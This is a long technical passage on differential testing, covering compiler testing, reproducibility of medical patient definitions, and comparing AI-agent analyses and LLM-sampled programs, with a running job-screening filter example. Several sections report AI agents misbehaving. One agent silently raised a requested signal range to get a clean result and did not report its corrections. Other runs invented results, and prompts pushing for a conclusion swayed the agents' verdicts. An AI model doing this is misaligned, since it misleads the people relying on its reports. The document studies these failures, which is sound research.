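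The 1999 C standard describes 191 kinds of such *undefined behaviour*. It also has 52 kinds of *unspecified behaviour*, where a compiler may choose among several options and need not choose consistently. One example is the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. Csmith avoids both, or at least ensures that the compiler's choice doesn't affect the output. To prevent division by zero, for example, it replaces each division with a small function that returns the first number unchanged if the second is zero.

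The standard lets each compiler make its own choice on another 114 points, such as the size of an integer. Yang and colleagues thought it impossible to write realistic C programs that avoid all of these, so they sorted compilers into groups that make the same choices and compared them only within a group.

These open points are like ambiguity in a screening specification, except that undefined behaviour allows any result, while a phrase such as "or equivalent" allows two or three readings. Grouping works for filters too. In the five-filter example, D is the only filter that does not count bootcamps. Without it, the other four disagree on 40 records, and the gap rule explains all of them. The bootcamp question then goes to the employer separately.

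This is harder with an instruction than with C, because an instruction doesn't list the points it leaves open, as the C standard often does. A reviewer may learn that "or equivalent" is ambiguous only because D applies it differently. If all five filters had counted bootcamps, the question would not have come up.

Testers also risk excluding too much. Even-Mendoza and colleagues point out that Csmith's precautions restrict the form of its programs, and that heavily tested compilers eventually become "immune" to them. Their version of the tool relaxes some of the precautions and checks for undefined behaviour only after two compilers' results differ, much as McKeeman had done. It found seven new wrong-code bugs that intensive testing with Csmith had missed. A tester of screening filters who dropped every incomplete record because the instruction doesn't cover blank fields would lose the 30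 applicants whom all five filters wrongly reject. Ambiguous applicants also still need a decision, whereas a compiler tester can discard an ambiguous program.

### Reducing a failing program

McKeeman had already automated the last step of the procedure. His software tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1. It kept each change that preserved the failure and undid the others. It stopped when a full round of attempts changed nothing. It typically cut programs of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

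The hard part is keeping the program valid. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, illustrate the problem with this program:

```
int main (void) {
  int x;
  x = 2;
  return x + 1;
}
```

Suppose a program correctly returns 3 when compiled with compiler A and returns something else when compiled with compiler B. If the reducer deletes the line `x = 2;`, the two results may still differ, so the deletion looks like progress. But the program now reads a variable that has no value, which is undefined behaviour, so the difference no longer shows that B is faulty. Further simplification is likely to keep the undefined behaviour.

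C-Reduce, the reducer that Regehr and colleagues built, therefore accepts a simplification only if the bug remains and a separate tool finds no undefined behaviour. It can make more than 50 kinds of simplification, some of which change many parts of a program at once. Regehr and colleagues tried it and three other reducers on 98 failing programs of 37 to 297 kilobytes, and in most cases at least one of the four got the program below half a kilobyte. C-Reduce's output was on average more than 25 times smaller than that of the tool that compiler developers most commonly used.

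Testers still rely on reduction. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) presents a short program, cut down from 6,697 lines, that returned 143 instead of 0 when LLVM compiled it. Invalid reductions still cause trouble. Regehr's *claude c compiler* (2026) describes testing a C compiler written by the AI model Claude and asking Codex, a coding agent, to repair the faults. Codex went badly wrong on one program because a poor reduction had introduced undefined behaviour.

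Reduction would also work on an applicant's record, as long as the simplified record still made sense and the filters still disagreed for the original reason.

### Why the compilers did not share mistakes

In a blog post on N-version programming, Regehr reported that in the better part of three years, the Utah group had never seen two independent compilers produce the same wrong result. He had half expected to, because an error in a standard textbook could have ended up in many compilers. Knight and Leveson's earlier finding that separately written programs often fail together might also have led the group to expect shared bugs.

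Regehr's explanation depends on how compilers work. The front end reads the source code and works out what it means. The middle end, or optimizer, rewrites the program in an internal form so that it runs faster, and the back end produces the processor instructions. Yang and colleagues sorted the bugs they had reported by the part of the compiler involved:

| Part of the compiler | GCC bugs | LLVM bugs |
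|---|---|---|
| Front end | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end | 49 | 75 |
| Back end | 17 | 74 |
| Not classified | 13 | 43 |

Only 10 of the 225 classified bugs were in a front end. In a typical optimizer bug, LLVM wrongly simplified a test. The test "x equals a, or x is less than b" can be shortened to "x is less than b" if a is less than b. One version of LLVM did this to "x equals 0, or x is less than −3". It compared 0 and −3 as unsigned numbers, which turns −3 into a very large positive number, so 0 counted as less than −3. For x = 0, the shortened test is false when it should be true.

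The programmer who wrote that check may have understood C correctly. GCC's optimizer uses a different internal form and different code, so there is little reason to expect the same mistake there. Regehr guessed that in experiments like Knight and Leveson's, more of the difficulty came from implementing what the specification said, where programmers are more likely to make similar mistakes.

This explanation is plausible, but Csmith mostly tested the areas where shared mistakes were least likely. Yang and colleagues designed it to test optimizers, and they acknowledge that it is poor at finding departures from the standard. It generated no floating-point arithmetic. Regehr allowed that compilers might fail together on obscure parts of C that the group did not test. Earlier work on one such part, the rules for "volatile" variables, had found mistakes in every compiler tested, but nobody had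 checked whether they were the same mistakes.

Regehr's observation also depends on the checksum, because it concerns two compilers producing the same wrong number out of billions, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every joint failure, even if the wrong outputs differed. Filters have only two possible outputs, so two filters that are wrong about the same item always agree, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

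### Agreement on a wrong answer

Yang and colleagues had also written that they had never seen an interesting split vote (a comparison without a clear consensus), but they found one soon after the paper appeared. In *split vote!*, an email of 12 July to a mailing list on the semantics of C, Regehr (2011) asked the experts there which compilers were wrong. GCC and two research tools printed 0, while Clang (the C compiler of the LLVM project) and the Intel and Microsoft compilers printed 1.

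The program compared −3 with a zero stored in a one-bit field. If the comparison is signed, −3 is less than zero and the program prints 0. If it is unsigned, −3 becomes about 4.3 billion and the program prints 1. Optimization was off, so the question was what the C standard requires. Regehr was fairly sure that 0 was right, but some readers of his blog argued that the standard was ambiguous and that 1 was at least defensible. The program contained a comma operator, which Csmith had only started generating the day before, and the standard doesn't clearly say how a one-bit field should behave after passing through that operator.

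One reader found that Microsoft's compiler printed 1 even without the comma operator. The argument from ambiguity does not apply there, so that compiler had a fault. With the comma operator, its output matched that of two compilers that may have been following a reasonable reading.

*The problem with differential testing* (Cuoq, 2013), a post on the blog of the C analysis tool Frama-C, describes a case in which both compilers Cuoq tried made the same error, so comparing their outputs did not reveal it. His program multiplied pairs of random numbers in two ways. One rounded the product once, and the other rounded it first to a higher precision and then to the ordinary one. Rounding twice occasionally gives a different result, and the program was supposed to print every such case. It printed nothing when compiled with either GCC or Clang. The machine code showed that both compilers had removed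 the difference between the two calculations, so the program was comparing a number with itself.

This is a weaker counterexample to Regehr's observation than it looks. Cuoq noted that his copy of GCC, supplied by Apple, seemed to use LLVM as its back end, just as Clang does, so the two failures may have been a single bug in shared code. But anyone comparing just those two compilers would have seen perfect agreement, and might have assumed from their different names that they were more independent than they were. Chen, Hu and colleagues warn in *An Empirical Comparison of Compiler Testing Techniques* (2016) that compilers with common code or a similar design can all produce the same wrong result. Filters written by one model with different random seeds may have the same problem.

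A reader commenting on Regehr's post on independence also raised a selection effect. The test never flags a mistake that every compiler makes, so never having seen one is weaker evidence than it seems that none exist. Regehr agreed that this could happen, and the only remedy he offered was to add more compilers and assume that one of them is right.

Regehr added that a result all compilers agree on is probably correct anyway, because C is defined more by its compilers than by its standard. His example was the remainder when the smallest possible integer is divided by −1. He thought the 1999 standard defined the result, but most compilers treated it as undefined, and the next standard was going to follow the compilers. That defence is reasonable for a programming language, where consistency is valuable in itself, but it doesn't work for screening. If every filter rejects applicants who left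 a field blank, their agreement gives the employer no reason to adopt the rule.

Another way around the problem is to test each compiler against itself. Le, Afshari and Su did this in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014). They recorded which parts of a program ran on a given input, then deleted some of the parts that did not. The output on that input should stay the same, so any change means the compiler is faulty. They reported 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM within eleven months. Huang and colleagues test generated decision code in a comparable way, by changing one attribute at a time. Changing only the career gap would expose the gap rule even if all five filters applied it.

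### Filters have no optimizer

Screening filters probably don't have the independence that Regehr observed in compilers. This is an inference from how the two kinds of program are built, and it depends on his explanation being right. Most of a compiler's code does work that the C standard doesn't describe, and two teams can do that work in entirely different ways. A filter, however, is almost entirely an interpretation of its specification. Each condition in filter C tests a column of the table, based on a phrase in the instruction or something the filter's author read into it. Filters are therefore more like the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment than like optimizers.

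Authors can interpret the same words differently. In the split vote, the compilers divided three to three over how to read a standard, and filters C and D each differ from the others. Comparison works well in such cases. But points that every author overlooks or misreads in the same way should be more common in a program that consists mostly of interpretation.

Regehr's 2026 test of the compiler written by Claude gives this inference some support. He found eleven bugs and described most of them as mistakes a person would make without reading the standard closely. He did not think his group had ever found one like that in GCC. Codex's summaries of its repairs complicate this evidence by placing more than half of the bugs in optimization code, but nearly all of them concern C's basic rules for the size and sign of integers. Regehr tested only one AI-written compiler, so it is unknown whether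 another model would have made the same mistakes.

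## One data instruction given to several research teams and AI agents, 2018–2026

If a filter is mostly an interpretation of its instruction, it helps to know how much competent people differ when they interpret the same instruction. Medical research provides a close test. To study a drug using insurance records, researchers first use a program, called a screening filter here, to select the patients who meet a list of criteria. Published papers describe these criteria in ordinary language, so other researchers can write their own filter and compare the patient lists.

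### Nine teams and one patient definition

Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues, in *Reproducible variability* (2023), had nine teams work from the same study description at a one-day workshop in September 2021. The description came from a paper Yasser Albogami and others had published earlier in 2021 on whether a class of diabetes drugs reduces flare-ups of chronic lung disease. The organizers chose that paper partly because it described its methods fully, with a flow chart of patient selection and a diagram of the time windows.

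The organizers also removed most other sources of variation, so the teams had to supply only the logic of the filters. They all used the same software and the same ready-made lists of diagnosis and drug codes, and the organizers ran all nine filters on the same insurance database. The 54 participants knew the tools, and each team included a data specialist and an epidemiologist or clinician.

The organizers and Albogami built a "master" filter with ten criteria to serve as the reference. It selected 6,196 of the roughly 571,000 patients who had started one of the drugs.

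On average, a team matched the master on four of the ten criteria, and every team deviated on at least four. All nine teams got the minimum age and the required year of earlier records right. One team deviated on the excluded conditions and four on previous insulin use. Teams had more trouble with criteria that combined several events and dates. For example, patients had to be adding the new drug to an existing diabetes treatment, and the teams implemented this in three ways.

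The resulting patient lists ranged from 2,159 to 63,619 people. Women made up 66% of the master list but only 57% and 58% of two teams' lists.

### Measuring the overlap

Ostropolets and colleagues compared the lists using the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of people on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

In the five-filter example, C and D have 340 accepted people in common, and 395 people are on at least one of their lists, so the index is 86%. The nine teams' lists had a median overlap of 9.4% with the master. The paper gives an interquartile range of 15.3% to 16.2%, which must be a mistake because that range has to contain the median. The best team reached 35.4%, and the worst had no patients in common with the master. The median overlap between teams was about as low, at 10.0%.

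The index ignores people whom both filters reject. This makes sense when filters reject nearly everyone, since two lists of 6,000 patients with nobody in common would agree on about 98% of the 571,000 people. But the index also falls when one list is much longer than the other. A list of 63,619 can't score above 9.7% against the master, even if it includes all 6,196 of the master's patients.

### Four readings of one clause

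The hardest criterion required "at least one inpatient or two outpatient encounters with T2D and CLRD" (type 2 diabetes and chronic lower respiratory disease) in the year before the first dose. Diagnoses or dispensed medication could serve as evidence. Ostropolets and colleagues list four ways the teams implemented this criterion, none of which matches the master.

The table applies all five versions to four invented patients. Except as noted in the column headings, each patient had two outpatient visits for lung disease and two separate ones for diabetes, all before the first dose, and took no lung medication.

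| Version of the clause | No complication | One inhaler from a pharmacy, no lung diagnosis | Second lung visit on the day of the first dose | One diabetes visit, no diabetes drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| A lung drug alone is enough | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| Visits must show a diagnosis or drug, up to the day before the first dose | accept | reject | reject | reject |
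| Same, but including the day of the first dose | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| The same visits must show both diseases | reject | reject | reject | reject |

Comparing the teams' four versions would flag the first three patients. A reviewer could then ask Albogami whether the two diseases had to appear at the same visit, whether an inhaler was enough, and whether the day of the first dose counted. A majority vote among the four versions would misclassify the third patient.

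The comparison would miss the fourth patient. The master asks for only one diabetes diagnosis, whereas all four teams' versions apply the "one inpatient or two outpatient" rule to diabetes as well. That is a natural reading of the words, so the teams' shared departure from the author's version is hardly a careless mistake. (In the full filter, this patient would fail anyway, because another criterion requires an earlier diabetes drug.)

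Even the organizers swapped the numbers when they summarized the patient definition in their paper, writing "1 outpatient or 2 inpatient encounters".

The effect of a misreading depends on how many people the criterion excludes. Only 7.8% of the patients who started the drug met the master's lung-disease criterion, so a slightly looser version could let in many more. But 99.2% met the requirement not to be pregnant, so different definitions of pregnancy could hardly change the list. A reviewer with limited time should start with the criteria that reject the most people.

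Ostropolets and colleagues blame natural language rather than the teams' skill, and recommend that researchers publish their code. The workshop supports this, although it tested only one description and gave the teams only eight hours.

In *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data* (2022), Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues rebuilt 150 published studies from their descriptions, using the same databases. In 21% of cases, the rebuilt population was less than half or more than twice the original size. They also checked how completely 250 papers described their methods, and had to make assumptions about all but three. One paper required more than one test confirming a patient's lung disease but didn't make clear when the tests had to take place. This and other gaps led to a 26% difference in the number of patients. Such differences also arose because some database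 owners had updated their records.

The estimated drug effects were much closer, with a correlation of 0.85 between the original and rebuilt studies, and they agreed about as well where the population sizes differed a lot. Two different groups of patients can produce the same average effect. That is reassuring for medicine, but a shortlist with the right average doesn't help an applicant who was wrongly rejected.

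### Double programming in clinical trials

Drug companies use this kind of comparison as a routine check. In *double programming*, two programmers each derive the same dataset from one written specification without looking at each other's code. The dataset might record which patients count as having completed treatment. Software then compares the two results value by value, and the programmers investigate the differences until none remain.

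This check catches a mistake that only one programmer makes. It can't catch a misreading that both share, or an error in the specification they both work from. The workshop gives a rough idea of how easily a shared misreading could go undetected. Four of the nine teams departed from the master on insulin use. If all four did so in the same way, then of the 36 possible pairs of teams, 20 would disagree, 10 would agree on the master's reading, and 6 would agree on the wrong one. For those six pairs, the check would not flag this criterion.

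If programmers resolve a difference by choosing a reading among themselves, their datasets will match, but the person who wrote the specification may never learn that it was ambiguous. Similarly, an employer would miss the bootcamp question if the people maintaining filters C and D settled it among themselves.

### From 29 teams to thousands of AI runs

Social scientists have run similar tests on whole analyses. In the best-known of these *many-analyst studies*, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

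In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) replaced the teams with AI agents. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate. It then cleaned the data, chose a statistical method and decided whether the results supported the hypothesis. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four models from 2025, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family. The analyses used the soccer data, an experiment on programmers working with AI tools, and a series of American election surveys. An AI auditor rejected about a third of the runs for problems such as invented results or estimating the wrong quantity.

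The results of the remaining analyses still varied widely, and in the election data they differed even in the direction of the effect. The agents had chosen different control variables, types of regression and ways of combining survey years.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the *persona*, the part of the prompt that set the agent's attitude. One persona doubted the hypothesis, another believed it, and the two most extreme ones told the agent to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most extreme persona than with the doubting one, depending on the dataset. Doubt and belief alone made only a modest difference. The choice of model mattered too, especially for the soccer and programming data.

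Personas could make a pool of filters more varied, but a persona that pushes for a particular result changes the instruction. If one agent is told that the employer wants a very short list, its extra rejections may reflect that sentence rather than the original specification.

A later experiment found that such pressure can change the conclusion with little effect on the calculations. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for supportive findings, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates hardly changed. This was mostly because the agent left out its rule for turning estimates into a verdict. A filter could also calculate everyone's experience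 correctly and then apply a different cutoff, which is another reason to compare intermediate values as well as decisions.

Bertran and colleagues also gave agents a much more detailed instruction, the documented method of one of the 29 human teams. The agents could depart from it where they saw good reason, yet their estimates clustered around the team's original result. This suggests a good written specification can remove much of the disagreement. However, the test measured an average effect, and the rebuilt medical studies had similar averages despite having quite different patients.

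Agents can also agree without testing anything if they recall the same published result. In pilot runs, some agents repeated the published soccer finding instead of analysing the data.

### Choices that a checklist leaves out

To find out why analyses differ, researchers usually draw up a list of decisions and record what each analyst chose. Bertran and colleagues did this for their soccer runs, but about a third of the 1,120 decisions they extracted didn't fit any category on the list.

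In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built the list from the code instead. Their system uses language models to break each program into individual decisions, match decisions that do the same thing, and group alternatives that answer the same question. They applied it to 204 of the AI analyses and to the 19 human teams in the soccer study that had shared their code. It found 317 questions that analyses could answer in different ways. Most came up in only a few analyses, but 17 were both common and contested. The earlier list lacked 60% of the questions that came up most often.

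Analysts disagreed about how to handle players who had no skin-tone rating. Their choice was statistically associated with their final conclusion, although Balaji and colleagues warn that they observed these choices and did not assign them at random. Screening filters raise the same blank-field problem, and a reviewer whose checklist covers only experience, skills and education might never think to ask about blanks.

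Between 7% and 9% of the decisions in the code were "silent", meaning the written report did not mention them. This estimate is shaky because using a different model to match the reports to the code roughly doubled it, and Balaji and colleagues haven't established which model was more accurate. Their count of 317 questions is also uncertain, as repeating the final grouping on identical input gave totals as low as about 281.

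Alizadeh and colleagues found four unstated decisions that changed which people entered an analysis. They asked AI agents to reproduce a published study of immigration and social policy, sometimes without its code. In the 1996 survey, an income of 999,996 meant that the person had not answered. The published description did not mention this, or how the original researchers had classified education, handled self-employment for people outside the labour force, or chosen a comparison country. Runs differed in how they resolved these points, which changed the number of people in the analysis by up to about 1,000. Once the agents had the original code, they reproduced the coefficients exactly.

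A loan filter that took the income code 999,996 literally would treat an applicant who skipped the question as having an income of almost a million. Comparing versions of the filter would expose the mistake only if at least one of them treated the value as missing.

### Do agents differ as much as people?

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, compared the 29 human soccer reports with 100 runs of one agent, GPT-5.2-Codex. They varied details that shouldn't matter, such as column names and hints about the expected answer. On a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agent's answers scored above 50.

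The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's clustered around 40 and 70. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because the agent rated its own conclusion and three data scientists rated each human report. Rewolinski and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the ambiguity of the question, since the human experts also disagreed. Still, running one agent repeatedly may produce many copies of two readings and miss a third that a person would have thought of.

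For most of the eleven datasets tested, runs beyond the first five rarely changed the overall assessment. The soccer data was one of three datasets that needed far more runs. The number of versions a reviewer needs therefore depends on how ambiguous the instruction is, which the reviewer may not know in advance.

Different agents make different analytic choices, which is a reason to mix them. In the immigration study, 95% of Codex's runs used ordinary linear regression and almost none used logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes. Claude Code used each in 70% of its runs. Codex's choices were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many combinations. But both agents departed from the human teams in the same direction when they combined several survey questions into one measure. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that both tended to include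 a more uniform set of questions than people did. Agents from two companies can evidently share a preference that human analysts don't have, and comparing the agents only with each other would hide it.

An agent's choices may also depend on the particular records it sees. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, test for this by resetting an agent and running it again on subsamples of the data. They measure how often the agent repeats its original analysis on subsamples where that analysis looks favourable, then divide this by how often it does so overall. A ratio of one means the result didn't influence the choice. In one application the ratio was 2.42, although the agent, GPT-6-Luna, had explicitly tried to restrain its search.

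The same test would suit an agent that looks at the applicants before writing its filter. The agent might add a condition because its first draft let through too many people, and would then be less likely to add it for a smaller batch. Several agents given the same oversized batch could all do this, so changing the records might reveal a condition that changing who writes the filter would not.

### A floor moved from 7 to 8

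In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, Inguglia (2026) describes an agent that changed a number in its instructions without saying so. He gave Claude Code and Codex the same task of hiding 100 simulated black-hole signals in artificial detector noise and counting how many a search program could find. The program counted a signal as found if its strength relative to the noise was above 8.

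For the second run, Inguglia asked for signals with strengths between 7 and 50. The detection threshold stayed at 8 throughout. Codex used the requested range, and the search found 99 of its 100 signals, missing one that measured 7.97. Claude Code used a range of 8 to 48 instead, and the search found all 100 of its signals. By raising the minimum to 8, Claude Code had removed the weak signals that would have tested the threshold.

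Neither agent asked about the range or pointed out that part of it lay below the threshold. Inguglia treats the episode as a finding about how agents interpret instructions, though he also says Claude Code pursued a clean result instead of the test he requested. Codex's reading was clearly more faithful, since "between 7 and 50" leaves little doubt that the range starts at 7.

The totals alone would hardly have revealed the change. If Codex drew its signal strengths evenly from the range, about two in 100 would fall below 8, and there was roughly a one in ten chance that none would. Both agents could then have reported 100 out of 100. The difference is obvious only from the ranges they used. Inguglia's comparison covers just two runs of one simple task, so it can't establish how often either agent makes such changes.

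Deviating from an instruction can be the right choice. In the first run, the instructions contained three technical mistakes, including file numbers that ran from 1 to 100 when the real ones ran from 0 to 99. Both agents corrected all three and got nearly identical results, but only Codex reported the corrections. Comparing the results would not have shown that Claude Code had departed from the instructions.

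Screening filters are easier to compare than these two runs because every filter can process the same records, whereas each agent here generated its own random signal strengths. Suppose an instruction tells the agents to accept applicants who score at least 7 on a test, but one filter requires 8. The filters will disagree about every otherwise qualified applicant who scores at least 7 but less than 8, and a reviewer who compares those applicants' scores will soon find the altered threshold. If nobody in this year's pool scores in that range, the filters will agree about everyone, and the higher threshold will go unnoticed until such a person applies.

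## Comparing programs sampled from language models, 2022–2026

Knight and Leveson needed 27 students to get 27 versions of a program, but a language model can write that many for a few cents. Valentin and colleagues paid $8.81, or about a fifth of a cent per program, to have GPT-4o write ten programs for each of 426 short exercises.

The programs differ because a language model picks each piece of text at random from the likely continuations. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks something other than the most likely one. Generating many programs this way from the same prompt is called *sampling*.

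The tester then runs all the programs on the same inputs and groups those that give identical outputs. Programs in the same group may have quite different code. In the five-filter example, A, B and E form one group, while C and D are each in their own group.

Early systems grouped the sampled programs to choose one of them. *BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) describes CodeT, a 2022 system that had a model write tests as well as programs. CodeT grouped the programs that passed the same tests and favoured groups with many programs and many tests. It chose wrongly whenever a group of wrong programs was bigger than the group of correct ones. Later researchers studied the disagreement between programs itself and have interpreted it in two ways.

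### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, assume that a clear description leads a model to write programs that behave alike, and an unclear one leads it to write programs that behave differently. Their system has four steps:

1. A language model writes some test inputs. The system makes many more by small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
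2. The model writes several programs, and the system runs them on all the inputs. If the outputs are identical, it treats the description as clear and returns one of the programs.
3. If the outputs differ, the system takes one program from each group. It asks the model to work out what in the description led to the differences and to write questions for the user.
4. The system adds the questions and the user's answers to the description, and the model writes a final program.

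Using GPT-4, the system flagged 140 of the 427 exercises in the MBPP benchmark, and ten researchers and developers answered its questions. Their answers raised the share of exercises GPT-4 solved from 71.0% to 80.8%. However, the participants could see test cases with the expected outputs, so they were looking up the answers. An employer who was asked whether a bootcamp counts as equivalent to a degree would have to decide without such a reference.

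The system also asks a question when the description is clear but one program has a bug. This helps reveal hidden criteria, because filter C's gap rule would probably lead the system to ask about career gaps. But a question such as "Should the filter reject applicants with gaps of more than 12 months?" makes the rule look like one reading of the instruction, and a busy employer might just say yes.

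The questions can also fail to address the ambiguity. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, adapted the system so that a model answered its own questions using the examples in the task. One task said to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels" without saying that the second step follows the first. DeepSeek-V3 interpreted the task correctly in 10% of its programs. The system asked five questions, four of them irrelevant, and got no clear answer to the fifth. None of the programs written after this clarification were correct.

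### Disagreement about clear descriptions

To test whether disagreement indicates ambiguity, researchers need clear and ambiguous descriptions of the same task. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different team from Csmith's, built such a benchmark in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*. They used a language model to write four ambiguous variants of each of 1,304 programming tasks. People checked the variants of 328 tasks.

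One of their examples, which could easily appear in a screening instruction, is a request to return items "filtered by" a threshold. This could mean keeping the items above the threshold or removing them. Two filters based on opposite interpretations would give opposite results for every applicant who meets the other conditions.

Yang and colleagues had each model write five programs per description and counted two programs as conflicting if one passed a test that the other failed. The table gives the average percentage of conflicting pairs on the 164 tasks from the HumanEval benchmark.

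| Programs compared | Clear description | Ambiguous description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4 | 14.1% | 28.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| CodeLlama | 24.0% | 38.6% |
| All five models together | 30.6% | 36.5% |

Ambiguous instructions increased conflict between programs within every model, but programs often conflicted even when the instruction was clear. If half of all instructions are ambiguous, these rates imply a 67% chance that an instruction is ambiguous when two GPT-4 programs for it conflict. The chance is only 54% when the two programs are drawn from all five models together. Pooling models produces more disagreements, but each is weaker evidence that the instruction is ambiguous.

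The supposedly clear descriptions may themselves be ambiguous, which would make disagreement look less informative than it is. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may disagree less.

Asking the model directly whether a description is ambiguous was a poor alternative. Only about half of the descriptions that the models called ambiguous were, which is what guessing would achieve if ambiguous and unambiguous descriptions were equally common. Claude 3.5 found nearly all the ambiguous ones, but only because it called almost everything ambiguous. Similarly, when Jia and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find and rewrite ambiguous descriptions, it changed 63% of the descriptions in one benchmark and 83% in another, and its programs got slightly worse.

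### Disagreement as a sign of error

Valentin and colleagues instead treat any disagreement as a sign that at least one program is wrong. They call the disagreement rate $I$ *incoherence*. As the five-filter example showed, the error rate $E$ is at least half of $I$ ($I\le 2E$).

It is easy to work out how much the bound misses. Let $B$ be the probability that both programs are wrong, and $D$ the probability that both are wrong in different ways. Exactly one program is wrong with probability $2(E-B)$, so

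$$I = 2E-2B+D.$$

For filters, $D=0$ because there is only one wrong answer. The bound is then lower than the true error by exactly $B$, the rate of coincident failure. In the five-filter example, $B$ is the gap of about three percentage points that comes mainly from the blank-field applicants.

Valentin and colleagues measured both quantities for 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. On MBPP the average error was 30.1% and the average incoherence was 12.0%. The equation implies that when one program is wrong on an input, a second program by the same model is also wrong at least 78% of the time on MBPP and at least 70% on HumanEval. Both figures are adjusted for random pairings that compare a program with itself. If the errors were unrelated, the second program would be wrong only 30% of the time on MBPP and 11% on HumanEval.

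Even so, the comparison detected a good share of the faulty tasks. Of the MBPP tasks on which a model made any errors, 69% showed some disagreement, and on HumanEval 66% did. More programs helped, as the results for GPT-4o show:

| Programs per task | MBPP tasks with errors detected | HumanEval tasks with errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | 77% | 83% |
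| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Temperature mattered about as much. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81% on MBPP and from 56% to 76% on HumanEval, at almost no extra cost. The low temperatures that programmers often choose for reliable code are therefore less suitable for comparing filters.

Agreement was much less informative than disagreement. On MBPP tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error was still 19%, compared with 30% on all tasks. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 5% and 11%. One possible reason for the difference is that MBPP's descriptions are shorter, averaging about 15 words to HumanEval's 68, according to Mu and colleagues. A short description, like many screening instructions, leaves more unspecified, and the model may fill the gaps the same way every time.

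Valentin and colleagues also prove how many trials it takes to be confident that incoherence is low. If 299 trials, each with two new programs and a new input, produce no difference, one can be 95% confident that $I$ is below 1%. This guarantee covers only incoherence, not errors that all the programs share.

Incoherence also depends on how many records a disagreement affects. Jia and colleagues use another measure, *semantic entropy*, which depends only on the sizes of the groups. If $p_i$ is the share of programs in group $i$, the entropy is $-\sum p_i \log p_i$. For filters A to E it is 0.95 (with natural logarithms), and it would be the same if C's gap rule rejected one applicant instead of 40. Semantic entropy is therefore suitable for finding rare differences, which would barely affect incoherence. Neither measure reflects differences that no test input has exposed.

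### Finding inputs that separate two programs

In Valentin and colleagues' experiment, using 10,000 inputs per task instead of 100 raised detection by only about six percentage points, because most inputs made by small random changes are easy or resemble earlier ones. Agreement on a thousand ordinary applicants is likewise weak evidence, because a gap rule has no effect on people without gaps.

He and colleagues use *coverage-guided fuzzing*, which changes inputs at random and keeps the ones that cause new parts of a program to run. In their design, the fuzzer runs one of the sampled programs, and all the others then process the inputs it saved. They argue that the choice of program should matter little because all the programs implement the same description, but that assumption is risky when looking for hidden criteria. If the fuzzer runs filter A, which never reads the career-gap column,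 changing that column never causes new code to run, so a long gap alone would not get a record saved. Fuzzing every filter in turn would avoid this problem.

A language model can search more deliberately for an input that separates two programs by reading both. *Mokav* (Etemadi, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to find a difference-exposing test, which is an input on which two programs give different outputs. The tool first runs both programs on an input where they agree and records any variable that takes a value in one program but never in the other. It then gives the model both programs and these observations, prompts it for a difference-exposing test, and runs both programs on the suggested inputs. If none works, the tool gives the model the results and prompts it again, up to ten times by default.

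In one example, two programs read four lengths and report whether any three form a triangle, a flat "segment" or neither. One program prints "SIGMENT" instead of "SEGMENT". Both print "TRIANGLE" for the lengths 4, 2, 1 and 3, and most inputs would not reveal the typo. The tool found it with 5, 2, 1 and 3.

Etemadi and colleagues tested the tool on 1,535 pairs of contest programs known to differ, and it separated 81.7% of them. An earlier method that also used a language model separated 37.3%, and a conventional test generator separated 4.9%. The tool failed on 280 pairs, so an unsuccessful search does not prove that two programs are equivalent.

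Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, describe a similar search called ProbeGen. They point out that it only has to produce inputs, which is easier than writing tests because tests also need the correct outputs. They compared programs written by various models with reference solutions, and about 18% of the programs that had passed the benchmark's own tests behaved differently from the reference.

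This kind of search would help where two filters differ but give the same results for the real applicants. If one filter requires a test score of 7 and another requires 8, a model that reads both programs can invent an applicant who scored 7.5. The employer can then decide whether 7.5 is enough before anyone with that score applies.

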